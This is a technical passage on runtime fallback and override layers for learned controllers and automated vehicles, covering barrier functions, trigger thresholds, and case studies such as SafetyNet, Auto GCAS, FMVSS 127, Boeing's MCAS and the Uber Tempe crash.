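A *shield*, as used here, removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Suppose the car from the earlier example is 23.4 metres from the obstacle and can accelerate at 2 m/s², hold its speed or brake. If it holds its speed for one cycle, it will be 21.9 metres away and will need 21.75 metres to stop, so the shield allows this. If it accelerates, it will need about 22.3 metres, more than it will have, so the shield removes that option. The policy can still choose either of the other two. Checking three actions is easy, but a robot arm with seven joints has far too many possible movements to list.

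A *control barrier function* is a formula h(x) that measures the safety margin. It is positive when there is room to spare and zero at the limit. For the car, it can be the gap g minus the stopping distance:

h = g − (0.2v + v²/12).

The controller must then satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. In words, the margin may shrink, but the rate at which it shrinks cannot exceed a fixed proportion of what is left. As the margin approaches zero, it has to stop shrinking. At each moment the override looks for the action u that is closest to the policy's choice and still meets this condition:

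minimize ‖u − u_L‖² subject to ∇h(x) · F(x, u) ≥ −γh(x),

where F(x, u) is the rate at which the state changes under action u, and ∇h(x) describes how the margin changes with the state.

For the car, the condition becomes an upper limit on its acceleration a:

a ≤ (γh − v) / (v/6 + 0.2).

With γ set to 1 per second and a speed of 15 m/s, the car may accelerate at up to 4.9 m/s² when the obstacle is 50 metres away. It must brake at 1.9 m/s² or more at 31.75 metres, and at 5.6 m/s² or more at 21.75 metres. A switch to the emergency brake would do nothing until the gap fell to about 23 metres and would then apply the full 6 m/s². The barrier function starts earlier and brakes more gently, which is better for passengers and for the drivers behind. However, it uses the same assumption about friction, so it also fails on the wet road. The inequality also assumes continuous control, so a computer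 that acts every 0.1 seconds needs an extra margin.

Small corrections can keep the car from hitting the obstacle, but they don't provide a way around it. If the policy keeps trying to drive forward, the car will stop and wait.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, use "shielding" more broadly, for any method that rejects or modifies individual actions. They recommend shielding for local problems, such as one action that would leave the safe region, and switching controllers when the assumptions behind the policy no longer hold or uncertainty grows too large. This seems right, because a planner that cuts one corner too closely may be fine a moment later, but if it has lost track of the other cars, its later actions are suspect too. In that case, switching helps only if the fallback can work without the information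 the planner has lost.

Zheng and colleagues describe the general principle as separating capability from authority. The policy can be as complex as its designers like, because it can affect the physical system only while the conditions for trusting it hold. An override that is active during training also affects what the policy learns, and a variant called Neural Simplex deliberately retrains the policy using moments when it was overridden.

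### SafetyNet, an early road test

SafetyNet, which Vitelli and colleagues built at Toyota's Woven Planet in 2021, used action replacement on a real car in San Francisco. Every path from the learned planner had to pass three groups of checks.

The first group of checks tested whether the car could physically follow the path, using limits on acceleration, jerk, curvature and how quickly the steering could change. The team took these limits from vehicle tests and then tightened several for comfort. The second group covered traffic law and rejected any path that ran a stop sign or a red light, violated the right of way, or left the drivable surface. The third group rejected paths that overlapped with the predicted positions of other road users, or that left too little distance, time to collision or time headway.

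If a path failed any check, the layer generated a set of alternatives that followed the lane. Some held the current speed, some kept a distance from the vehicle ahead, and some were emergency stops. The layer discarded the alternatives that failed the same checks and chose the one closest to the planner's original path:

τ = argmin ‖τ̄ − τᵢ‖₂,

where τ̄ is the rejected path and τᵢ are the alternatives that passed. This keeps as much of the planner's intention as possible. It also means that the layer picks an emergency stop only when nothing closer to the original path is acceptable.

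The team tested the system in simulation on 80 hours of recorded driving, divided into 25-second scenes. The table gives events per 1,000 miles.

| Event | Planner alone | With fallback layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision (closer than 5 cm) | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close call (within 25 cm, or too little time to collision or headway) | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Discomfort braking (jerk below −5 m/s³) | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
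| Passiveness (over 5 m/s slower than the human driver, and behind him) | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

The layer made braking much smoother even though it includes an emergency brake, probably because it rejects jerky paths as well as dangerous ones. Steering jerk was one of its most common triggers.

Close calls fell much less than collisions. One possible reason is that a close call counts only if no collision occurs, so a collision that the layer narrowly prevents is counted as a close call instead. Another is that the layer's checks rely on predictions, and the team says the layer did not fully account for their uncertainty.

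Apart from adjusting its speed, the simulated traffic kept to its recorded paths, so nobody swerved or changed lanes in response to the car.

The team drove just over 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with human safety drivers. These drives showed that the system could handle merges, pedestrians and parked cars, but they covered too few miles to measure its collision rate. At the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, 150 miles would produce fewer than one collision on average.

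SafetyNet's rule also lacks Simplex's recoverability check. It tests whether the planner's path is acceptable now, but does not require that the car still have a good alternative after following that path for a moment. In the simulated failure with the oncoming vehicle, a recoverability check might have rejected the path that brought the car close to the lane boundary, if it had allowed for the other vehicle's sudden change of speed.

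### The two stacks in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

The 2026 Mercedes-Benz CLA brings a similar combination to ordinary customers. Its driving software, which Mercedes developed with Nvidia, runs two complete systems, or "stacks", in parallel. Nvidia describes one as an end-to-end AI stack, which uses a model called Alpamayo to turn sensor data into a driving plan. The other is a safety-certified stack with separate perception and planning modules. Unlike SafetyNet's fallback layer, this second stack has its own perception, so it may detect an obstacle that the AI misses.

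The part that corresponds to a decision module is less clear. Nvidia has given at least three brief descriptions of how the car chooses between the stacks. According to TechInformed, chief executive Jensen Huang said at the CES trade show in 2026 that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns the car to "a simpler, safer guardrail system" when confidence is low. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports a different account from Sarah Tariq, who leads Nvidia's driving software, in which the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, usually the AI's. A diagram in an Nvidia product brief shows a choice between a "Validated E2E Plan" and a "Fallback Plan", with labels for anomalies, uncertainty and safety guardrails.

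Huang's version switches based on confidence, while Tariq's compares two paths. If the AI confidently proposes a path that would hit a cyclist, a confidence test alone would accept it, but a comparison could reject it if the classical stack had seen the cyclist. The diagram suggests that the car may use both tests.

These accounts don't explain how the evaluator measures confidence, where it sets its thresholds, or how it weighs comfort against safety. They also don't specify whether it checks that the classical stack can still recover, or when it returns control to the AI. Apart from Tariq's "usually", they don't indicate how often the classical stack takes over. Without this information, an outsider can't tell how much protection the classical stack adds.

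NVIDIA points out that the CLA was the best performer of 2025 in Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. The driver-assistance part of that rating covers features such as emergency braking, lane keeping and speed assistance, but it does not directly test the arbitration between the two stacks.

The human driver is still the last fallback. *Mercedes Now Available With Hands-Free Highway Driving In The U.S* (Rivers, 2026) describes the system as Level 2, which means the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. Rivers reported in November that customers in California would get it late in 2026. In China, Mercedes works with a different company, Momenta, according to heise online's *On the road in the Mercedes CLA with Level 2++*, so the version there is not evidence about Nvidia's design.

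La Rocco, in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin*, found the system cautious on an earlier drive in California, where it tended to wait rather than use gaps in traffic. In Berlin in October 2026, it handled cargo bikes, reversing trucks and temporary lane markings without his intervention. But it took one right turn a little too briskly, and a cyclist had to swerve slightly around the car. An observer in the passenger seat could not tell which stack had chosen that path.

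### Handing control back

An override that works well can still cause trouble when it returns control to the policy. Suppose the car in the braking example is 23.2 metres from the obstacle, slightly less than the gap it needs. The fallback brakes for one cycle, and the car slows to 14.4 m/s. Ignoring the brake delay, it is now about 21.7 metres away and needs a gap of 21.6 metres, so it passes the check. If the policy then regains control and holds that speed, the car fails the check on the next cycle, and the passengers feel the brakes grab, release and grab again.

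This rapid switching, which engineers call *chattering*, can be dangerous as well as unpleasant. Two controllers that are each stable on their own can destabilize a system when they alternate quickly, because each keeps interrupting the other's correction. Two common remedies are to make the fallback keep control for a minimum time and to set a stricter threshold for handback than for takeover.

Jäger and colleagues chose a minimum time, or *dwell time*. Their delivery robot returns to the learned policy only if the policy's next state is recoverable and

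t ≥ t_HA + T_d,

where t_HA is the moment when the fallback took over and T_d is the dwell time. They set T_d to 12.45 seconds, the longest time that the fallback had needed to bring the robot back to its path in the relevant simulations. The delay applies only to handback, so the fallback can still take over at once.

The drawback is that the robot always waits as long as the worst case requires. After a small error, it might be back on its path in two seconds but still drive at the fallback's lower speed for another ten. This helps explain why the combined system was hardly faster than the fallback alone on a track with a sharp corner every few metres. The team suggests an *average* dwell time, which would permit some quick switches if they are rare enough overall but would require closer monitoring.

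Nesti and colleagues set a stricter threshold for returning control to the policy than for taking it away, an approach known as *hysteresis*. Their fallback takes over when the pendulum's instability index reaches 1 and returns control only when the index falls below 0.1. The pendulum takes longer to get there after a hard push than after a gentle one, so the delay adjusts to the size of the disturbance. The team chose 0.1 by experiment. A higher value would return control sooner, but with the index closer to the takeover threshold.

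Mehmood and colleagues use neither remedy in their basic design. The policy regains control as soon as a new sequence passes the check, even if the previous one failed. Their proof still guarantees safety, because every command comes from a checked sequence, but it doesn't guarantee smooth operation, since a system can switch back and forth many times a second without leaving the safe set.

Both remedies assume that the cause of the takeover will go away once the system stabilizes. That is plausible after a push or a badly planned turn, but not after a sensor failure. The trigger therefore needs to record why it fired, and after a hardware fault the handback rule should require a repair or a successful self-test, even if the system looks stable.

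## Setting the trigger when the detector is uncertain

Braking whenever an obstacle is less than 23.25 metres away makes sense only if the obstacle is real. A shadow can look like a pedestrian on camera, and the detector may assign only a 2% probability to a person being there. The designer has to decide how likely a hazard must be before the fallback takes over.

### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, given the detector's measurements. Let C be the average harm from a false activation. Needless hard braking, for example, usually just annoys the passengers but occasionally causes a rear-end crash. Let H be the average harm from a hazard that nothing prevents. Suppose for now that the fallback always works and that a justified activation does no harm.

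If the fallback acts, the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If it stays idle, the expected cost is pH. Acting is cheaper when

pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(C + H).

If missing a real hazard is 200 times as bad as a false activation, the fallback should trigger when the probability of a hazard exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5%. A car should therefore brake for an obstacle that has only a 1% chance of being real.

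Most fallbacks work only part of the time. If e is the share of the harm that the fallback removes, acting saves peH instead of pH, and the rule becomes

p > C/(C + eH).

With e = 0.8 and the same costs, the threshold rises to 1/161, or about 0.6%. A weaker fallback requires stronger evidence because each activation prevents less harm. If the fallback makes the hazard worse, as when the Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath it, e is negative and no value of p justifies activating it.

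Much of trigger design is deciding how long to wait. Waiting usually gives the detector better evidence, but it also lowers e, because a car that brakes later is less likely to stop in time.

The rule also works only if p is calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the cases the detector rates at 2% turn out to be hazards. The raw scores of neural networks often aren't calibrated, so engineers have to check them against recorded outcomes. The rule also assumes that C and H can be measured in the same unit, which is debatable when one is a jolt and the other is a death.

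### Rare hazards and frequent false alarms

In a hypothetical example, a fleet's trigger judges one million driving situations, 10 of which are real hazards. The detector catches 99% of the hazards and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the harmless situations. On average, it catches 9.9 hazards and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its activations are justified even though both error rates are low.

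The layer is still worth having if a hazard is more than about 101 times as bad as a false activation, because it prevents 9.9H of harm and adds 1,000C. If the fallback succeeds only 80% of the time, it prevents 7.92H, and a hazard has to be more than about 126 times as bad.

These ratios depend on how common hazards are. If better training makes the learned policy ten times safer, the same trigger will catch about one hazard per million situations but still fire falsely 1,000 times. The break-even ratio then rises to about 1,010. An engineer who improves the policy should therefore reconsider the trigger.

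A layer can also do more good than harm overall even when its threshold is set wrong. Suppose the designer widens the safety margin, which raises detection to 99.5% and false alarms to 0.15%. The layer now catches 9.95 hazards for 1,500 false activations, or about 151 per hazard. If a hazard is 200 times as bad as a false activation, the layer is still worthwhile overall. But widening the margin caught only 0.05 more hazards for 500 more false activations, or 10,000 per extra hazard. The threshold rule applies to each extra activation, so the designer should not have widened the margin.

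### Reducing both kinds of error

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires better evidence, which designers usually get by adding sensors. The table applies four rules to the invented fleet, assuming that every sensor has the error rates above and errs independently of the others.

| The fallback acts if an alarm comes from | Hazards caught, out of 10 | False activations | Delay |
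|---|---|---|---|
| The only sensor | 9.90 | 1,000 | Until that sensor responds |
| Either of two sensors | 9.999 | 2,000 | Until the faster one responds |
| Both of two sensors | 9.80 | 1 | Until the slower one responds |
| Any two of three sensors | 9.997 | 3 | Until the second one responds |

Voting among three sensors gives fewer false alarms and fewer missed detections than a single sensor if their errors are independent, but real sensors' errors rarely are. Low sun can blind two cameras at once. If a tenth of a sensor's 1,000 false alarms have a cause that also triggers a second sensor, requiring the two to agree leaves about 100 false activations, instead of the one expected if their errors were independent. A camera paired with a radar does better than two cameras because different conditions cause their errors.

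A *persistence requirement* makes the trigger wait until the detector has reported the hazard several times in a row. With a reading every 0.1 seconds, waiting for three readings adds 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 3 metres. The requirement filters out brief errors, such as a reflection that appears in one camera frame, but it doesn't help when the detector mistakes a billboard of a pedestrian for a real one, because the billboard looks the same in every frame. It can also delay the response to a real hazard by more than 0.2 seconds, because the count restarts if the detector misses the hazard once.

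Warning a person first takes much more time. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 22.5 metres at 15 m/s before touching the brakes. That roughly doubles the distance at which the detector must trigger, and evidence is weaker at long range. A false warning does less harm than false braking, but people start to ignore a system that warns too often.

The response can also be graded, so that the car brakes lightly on weak evidence and hard on strong evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that needless hard braking does 1 unit of harm and a hazard does 200. Light braking does 0.05 units of harm and prevents 30% of the hazard's harm. Light braking is then better than nothing once p exceeds about 0.08%, and hard braking is better than light braking once p exceeds about 0.7%.

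Braking in stages takes more distance than braking hard immediately. A car at 15 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² for half a second and then at 6 m/s² needs 4.8 metres more to stop than one that brakes at 6 m/s² from the start. But it needs 2.7 metres less than a car that waits half a second for confirmation and then brakes at 6 m/s².

### The F-16's ground collision system

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter to keep it from flying into the ground. It overrides a human pilot instead of a learned policy, but its designers also had to decide when it should take over. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, ground collisions account for about half of all F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths.

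A developer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed despite all the added warning systems. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) explain in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* that a warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react and maneuver. Such early warnings were so often needless that pilots learned to ignore them. Other pilots missed the warnings because they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious from high acceleration.

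Auto GCAS has three top-level requirements, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: it must not keep the pilot from carrying out the mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

The system becomes inactive if preventing a collision might conflict with either of the first two. For example, the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to an open-source version for other aircraft, says the system should switch off if it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, because it might otherwise pull the aircraft into the ground.

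It may seem odd to rank the purpose of a safety system last. But the guide points out that pilots turn off a system that keeps interfering, and then it protects nobody. In terms of the threshold rule, the cost of a false activation is not just C but

C + qB,

where q is the chance that the activation leads the pilot to switch the system off, and B is the value of all the protection lost as a result. B can be far larger than C.

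The computer places the aircraft's satellite-based position on a digital terrain map and scans a fan-shaped area ahead, angled into any turn. It divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a simple profile of the ground. It then predicts the path the aircraft would take if the recovery began immediately, with a roll to wings-level and a 5 g pull-up. The recovery starts when this predicted path touches the profile.

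The computer predicts the recovery rather than the current course, so a pilot can dive at a mountain without activating the fallback as long as a pull-up would still clear the mountain. The trigger fires close to the edge of the recoverable set, with an altitude buffer for errors.

This timing also lets the system avoid nuisances, or recoveries that a pilot would consider needless. Griffin and colleagues note that an automatic system needs no time to react, so it can wait until the pilot can no longer avoid the crash. A recovery at that point interrupts nothing the pilot could have completed safely. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks avoiding nuisances above recovering the aircraft, and describes how the developers worked out what counts as a nuisance by using a recovery system that pilots activate themselves. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping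 the warfighter safe* reports that changes after 2010 to the predicted paths, recoveries and altitude buffers both widened protection and reduced potential nuisances.

The system has a good record. Air Combat Command reports that testing, which ended in 2010, included 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the software, and in May of that year it saved a pilot and aircraft for the fourth time. The FAA VAIL guide, which is undated, states that no F-16 had been lost to this type of accident in the more than eight years since installation. The absence of losses is stronger evidence than the number of saves, which leaves out any crashes that happen because the trigger fails to fire. The test recoveries show that the maneuver works, but not how often the system fires needlessly on ordinary missions.

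The F-16's cautious ranking is workable for two reasons. Mountains do not move, so the computer can wait until the last moment without much risk of surprise. A trained pilot is also usually still flying when the system goes inactive. In a robotaxi, an inactive fallback leaves only the learned policy in control, so doing nothing when unsure is a much riskier default.

### The US rule on automatic emergency braking

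Emergency braking systems in cars have to judge vehicles and pedestrians that can change course at any moment. A US safety standard, FMVSS 127, will require such a system on all new light vehicles. NHTSA estimated in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that the standard would save at least 362 lives a year and prevent or reduce more than 24,000 injuries.

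*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) requires the car to warn the driver and then brake. In track tests, the car must not touch the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 80 km/h if the driver does nothing, and up to 100 km/h if the driver brakes moderately. Similar tests use pedestrian mannequins.

Two further tests check for false activations, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car approaches a flat steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches, which some sensors have misread. In the other, it drives between two stationary vehicles 4.5 metres apart. The system fails either test if it adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the driver's own braking.

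Consumer Reports wanted a limit of zero, because braking at 0.25 g is noticeable to passengers and could distract the driver. NHTSA replied that light braking is hard to distinguish from wind or tire friction, and that braking below the limit is unlikely to cause a crash.

NHTSA acknowledges that the two tests are only a baseline and "by no means comprehensive". A system that brakes falsely on one steel plate in 1,000 would almost always pass. A suppliers' group objected that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any specific test. NHTSA kept the tests anyway, to stop known weaknesses from returning. It declined to accept paperwork under ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 as a substitute. It also decided not to require cars to record their emergency braking, although such records would help show how often cars brake falsely in traffic.

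Carmakers object mainly to the ban on contact, which they say forces the system to brake before it can be sure. The physics supports part of their argument. To stop short of a stationary vehicle, a car braking at b must start when the time to collision is

t = v/(2b).

To stop before a stationary obstacle, a car decelerating at 8 m/s² must start braking about 0.7 seconds before impact at 40 km/h and 1.4 seconds before impact at 80 km/h. Moving two metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at either speed. At 80 km/h, the system therefore has to brake while the driver could still steer around the obstacle. Honda told NHTSA that current systems would have to brake with "significantly reduced recognition reliability". Bosch reported that, at around 75 km/h, it was difficult to combine data from several sensors consistently in time to brake.

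NHTSA answered that swerving works only if there is free space beside the car and the driver has the skill to use it, and that a well-designed system should not brake falsely. It cited one 2023 model, out of six tested, that had avoided the vehicle ahead at least once in every required condition. But in the hardest condition, that model succeeded in only two of five attempts. Because the standard does not allow repeat attempts, this result showed that meeting it was feasible but not that the car could do so reliably.

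On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that they still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

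Despite its title, the announcement describes a proposal, and the 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts it. A road-safety group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The main industry association has also challenged the standard in court. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reported in April that the case had been on hold since February 2025.

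NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and its risks. With good data, it could estimate how many needless stops occur for each crash prevented, which it cannot do from two track tests.

### Triggers that look for unfamiliar situations

Auto GCAS and emergency braking each detect a specific hazard. A learned policy can also fail in ways that nobody listed, so many researchers build triggers that detect unfamiliar inputs. An *out-of-distribution detector* measures how far the current input lies from the data on which the policy was trained or succeeded. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers typically treat detecting unreliable behavior as out-of-distribution detection.

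But the threshold rule requires the probability of harm, and an unfamiliar situation may be harmless. A parade float in the next lane is unusual but no reason to brake, and a planner can run a red light on a familiar street. The policy's actions are not a simple guide to harm either. According to the thesis, some modern policies generate very different actions from one moment to the next. For example, a robot arm might reach around the left side of a cup and then the right, and both could work.

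*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tries to track actual failure more closely by combining a run of consecutive unfamiliar observations, which is a form of persistence requirement, with high uncertainty about the next action. The method measures unfamiliarity in the policy's internal representation of the scene instead of the raw camera image, because anomalies there are a better sign of failure. New wallpaper, for example, may change many pixels without affecting how the robot grips a cup.

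The method sets its thresholds using a few successful runs and no failures, which is practical because failures are rare and hard to collect. Designers can estimate from successful runs how often the trigger would fire when nothing is wrong, but not how many failures it would catch or how likely a failure is once it fires.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) also calibrates on safe data, but it compares each scene with specific dangers. A language model lists possible failures, such as "near human" or "high temperature", and a second model turns these phrases and a description of the scene into vectors. The system marks the scene as unsafe if it is closer to a danger than nearly all the safe examples are. The paper uses this test to steer fallback paths away from danger and assumes that a separate monitor triggers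 the fallback, but the test could also serve as the trigger.

With ten listed dangers, the best vector model for each dataset recognized 97% of unsafe descriptions in a synthetic boating dataset, 83% in a synthetic driving dataset and 82% in data from a walking robot. These models correctly passed 97% to 98% of the safe descriptions. The choice of model mattered a great deal, since the one that scored 97% on the boating data recognized only 59% of the unsafe descriptions from the robot. Replacing the ten dangers with the single concept "safe" reduced the average accuracy on safe and unsafe cases to between 50% and 63%, where 50% is chance. This suggests that a trigger needs some description of what might go wrong, and that a general measure of distance from normality is a poor substitute.

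Even the robot result would be hard to use for emergency braking. In the invented fleet, a detector that catches 82% of hazards and wrongly flags 2% of harmless situations would catch 8.2 hazards and cause about 20,000 false activations. It would be worth using only if a hazard were more than about 2,400 times as bad as a false activation.

The timing of alarms is a further problem. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (November 2026) compares monitors that read a robot policy's internal activity. On two sets of simulated tasks, a monitor that used all of this activity raised the alarm sooner than one that used a smaller set of named features. But 29% to 38% of the full-activity monitor's alarms came before the failure had begun, compared with 7% to 21% for the other monitor. Such an alarm may be a true early sign or a false alarm that happened to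 precede a failure, and we can't tell which from its timing alone. Most alarms from both monitors came after the failure had begun, when a fallback may have little left to prevent.

These tests are also too small to measure the false-alarm rates that a deployed trigger needs. One used 77 failed and 88 successful runs. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms in 88 successful runs, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, or 30 times the rate in the invented fleet. The physical robot had only eight successful runs. Nearly half of the 165 runs in the first test failed, so most alarms in such a test can be correct even if almost all of the same monitor's alarms would be false on a policy that rarely fails.

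For now, out-of-distribution detectors are better suited to triggering mild responses than drastic ones. A warehouse robot can pause for two seconds or ask an operator to look at its camera feed, and even many false alarms would cause little disruption. A car on a highway can slow slightly and leave a larger gap while its other sensors gather evidence, but it should not brake hard just because the scene looks unfamiliar.

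## How triggers fail: false alarms, missed hazards and wrong readings

A well-chosen threshold helps only if the trigger receives an accurate measurement of the hazard and is allowed to act on it. Accident reports and recalls show four causes of failure: a broken sensor, software that misreads a working sensor, a trigger that designers weakened to avoid false alarms, and a missing rule for the situation. Engineers need to know which one occurred, because fixing one can leave the others in place or make them worse.

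### One faulty input: Boeing's MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which make it easier to pull the nose up too far when it is already at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a fixed rule that pushed the nose down. MCAS overrode human pilots rather than a learned policy, but it had the same parts as any fallback layer: a trigger, a fixed response and a rule for handing back control.

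The trigger used the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A vane on each side of the aircraft's nose measured it, but MCAS used only one vane on each flight. If the reading was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt it with a switch on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switch.

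On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement vane that read 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, found in their 2019 final report that MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the reading from one vane on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after takeoff, while the other vane read about 15. MCAS activated again, the crew lost control, and 157 people died.

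Boeing had limited how far each activation could move the tail, but not the total movement across activations. The tail could move just under 5 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations could take it close to its limit. The handback rule made this worse because the pilots' correction ended one event and the same false reading then started another.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and counter an unwanted activation, an assumption the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing's simulator tests included the uncommanded tail movement but not the broken vane that would cause it. In the real flights, the broken vane also set off a stall warning and made the airspeed and altitude readings disagree,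 so the crews had to interpret several alarms at once.

The US Federal Aviation Administration let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in November 2020 with a redesigned MCAS. The new version compares both angle-of-attack vanes and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once per event, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column. With only two vanes, the system can detect a disagreement but can't identify which vane is wrong, so it has to give up its protection. That loss matters little here, since pilots rarely fly at the angles where MCAS is useful.

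A fallback layer over a learned policy needs these limits even more. The Lion Air captain could counter the system's commands, and a different crew had landed the same aircraft safely the evening before by switching off the motor that moves the horizontal stabilizer. A learned policy has no way to switch off the fallback layer, so if the layer discards the policy's output because of one bad reading, nothing else in the control loop opposes the mistake.

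### Misread scenes: braking for nothing

A trigger can also fail when all its sensors work. For example, a car can brake hard for a shadow, an overpass or a truck in another lane, which drivers call "phantom braking".

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022, after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. None of the complaints reported a crash. By May, NHTSA had received 758 complaints. Also in February 2022, it began a similar inquiry into about 1.7 million Honda CR-Vs and Accords, based on 278 complaints, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. In April 2024, it upgraded the Honda case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall request. By then the inquiry covered nearly 3 million vehicles and 47 reported crashes. Honda suggested that some owners had misunderstood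 the system's limits. Neither inquiry had led to a recall by early 2025.

These counts are weak evidence of how often the cars brake needlessly. The first 354 complaints amount to one for every 1,175 Teslas, but most drivers who experience needless braking never report it to a regulator, and some who do may have failed to notice a real hazard. A complaint also can't show what the software detected.

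Tesla did identify the cause of a smaller recall. On 23 October 2021, it sent a software update to cars in its test programme for automated driving. After a car woke from standby, communication between two computer chips could fail, which made the neural networks that process video run less consistently. The networks sometimes miscalculated a nearby vehicle's speed, and the car warned the driver or braked when no collision was imminent. Tesla recalled 11,704 cars and knew of no crashes. Within hours of the release, it had begun to roll back the update or switch off emergency braking in the affected cars, and on 25 October it began sending out a corrected version.

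Switching off automatic braking immediately ended the false activations, but it also meant the system would not brake in a real emergency. That was probably sensible for two days with a driver at the wheel. The lasting repair restored the information the trigger needed, without changing the threshold.

### A trigger weakened to avoid false alarms: Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. According to the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept changing her label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into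 the car's path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software recognized that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay any emergency response for one second at this point, which engineers called "action suppression". The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the human operator time to take over. Uber had added it to keep the car from braking or swerving violently in response to the system's frequent false alarms.

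The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car then sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It did not brake hard, because Uber had reserved hard braking for collisions that the car could still avoid completely. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

A rough calculation shows what the second was worth. The car was travelling at about 19.3 m/s and was about 22 metres away when the suppression began. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², the maximum that Uber allowed, its speed at impact would have been

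v = √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s,

or about 29 km/h. This leaves out the time that brakes take to build up force. She would still have been hit, but with less than a quarter of the energy. A rule that permits hard braking only when it can prevent the collision entirely treats this reduction as worthless.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking while its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

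The only fallback left was the operator, who was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. But the layer's design made her job harder, because no alarm sounded when the suppression began. Uber later removed the suppression, allowed harder braking even when it could only make a crash less severe, and changed a radar frequency so that the Volvo system could stay on.

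### Why moving the threshold helps one error and hurts the other

Honda and Tesla owners complained about too much braking, and Uber's car braked too little. A simple model shows why an engineer can't solve both problems by adjusting the threshold. Suppose a detector gives every scene a danger score. The scores of harmless scenes follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of real hazards follow one centred on d, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the trigger fires above a threshold t, then

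false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t) and miss rate = Φ(t − d),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Raising t lowers the false-alarm rate and raises the miss rate. Only a larger d, which means that hazards and harmless scenes look more different to the detector, can lower both.

A second sensor can increase d. If two equally good sensors have errors with correlation ρ, averaging their scores gives an effective separation of

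d′ = d · √(2/(1 + ρ)).

| Detector | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, d = 3 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| The same sensor, stricter threshold | 2.0 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| The same sensor, looser threshold | 1.0 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
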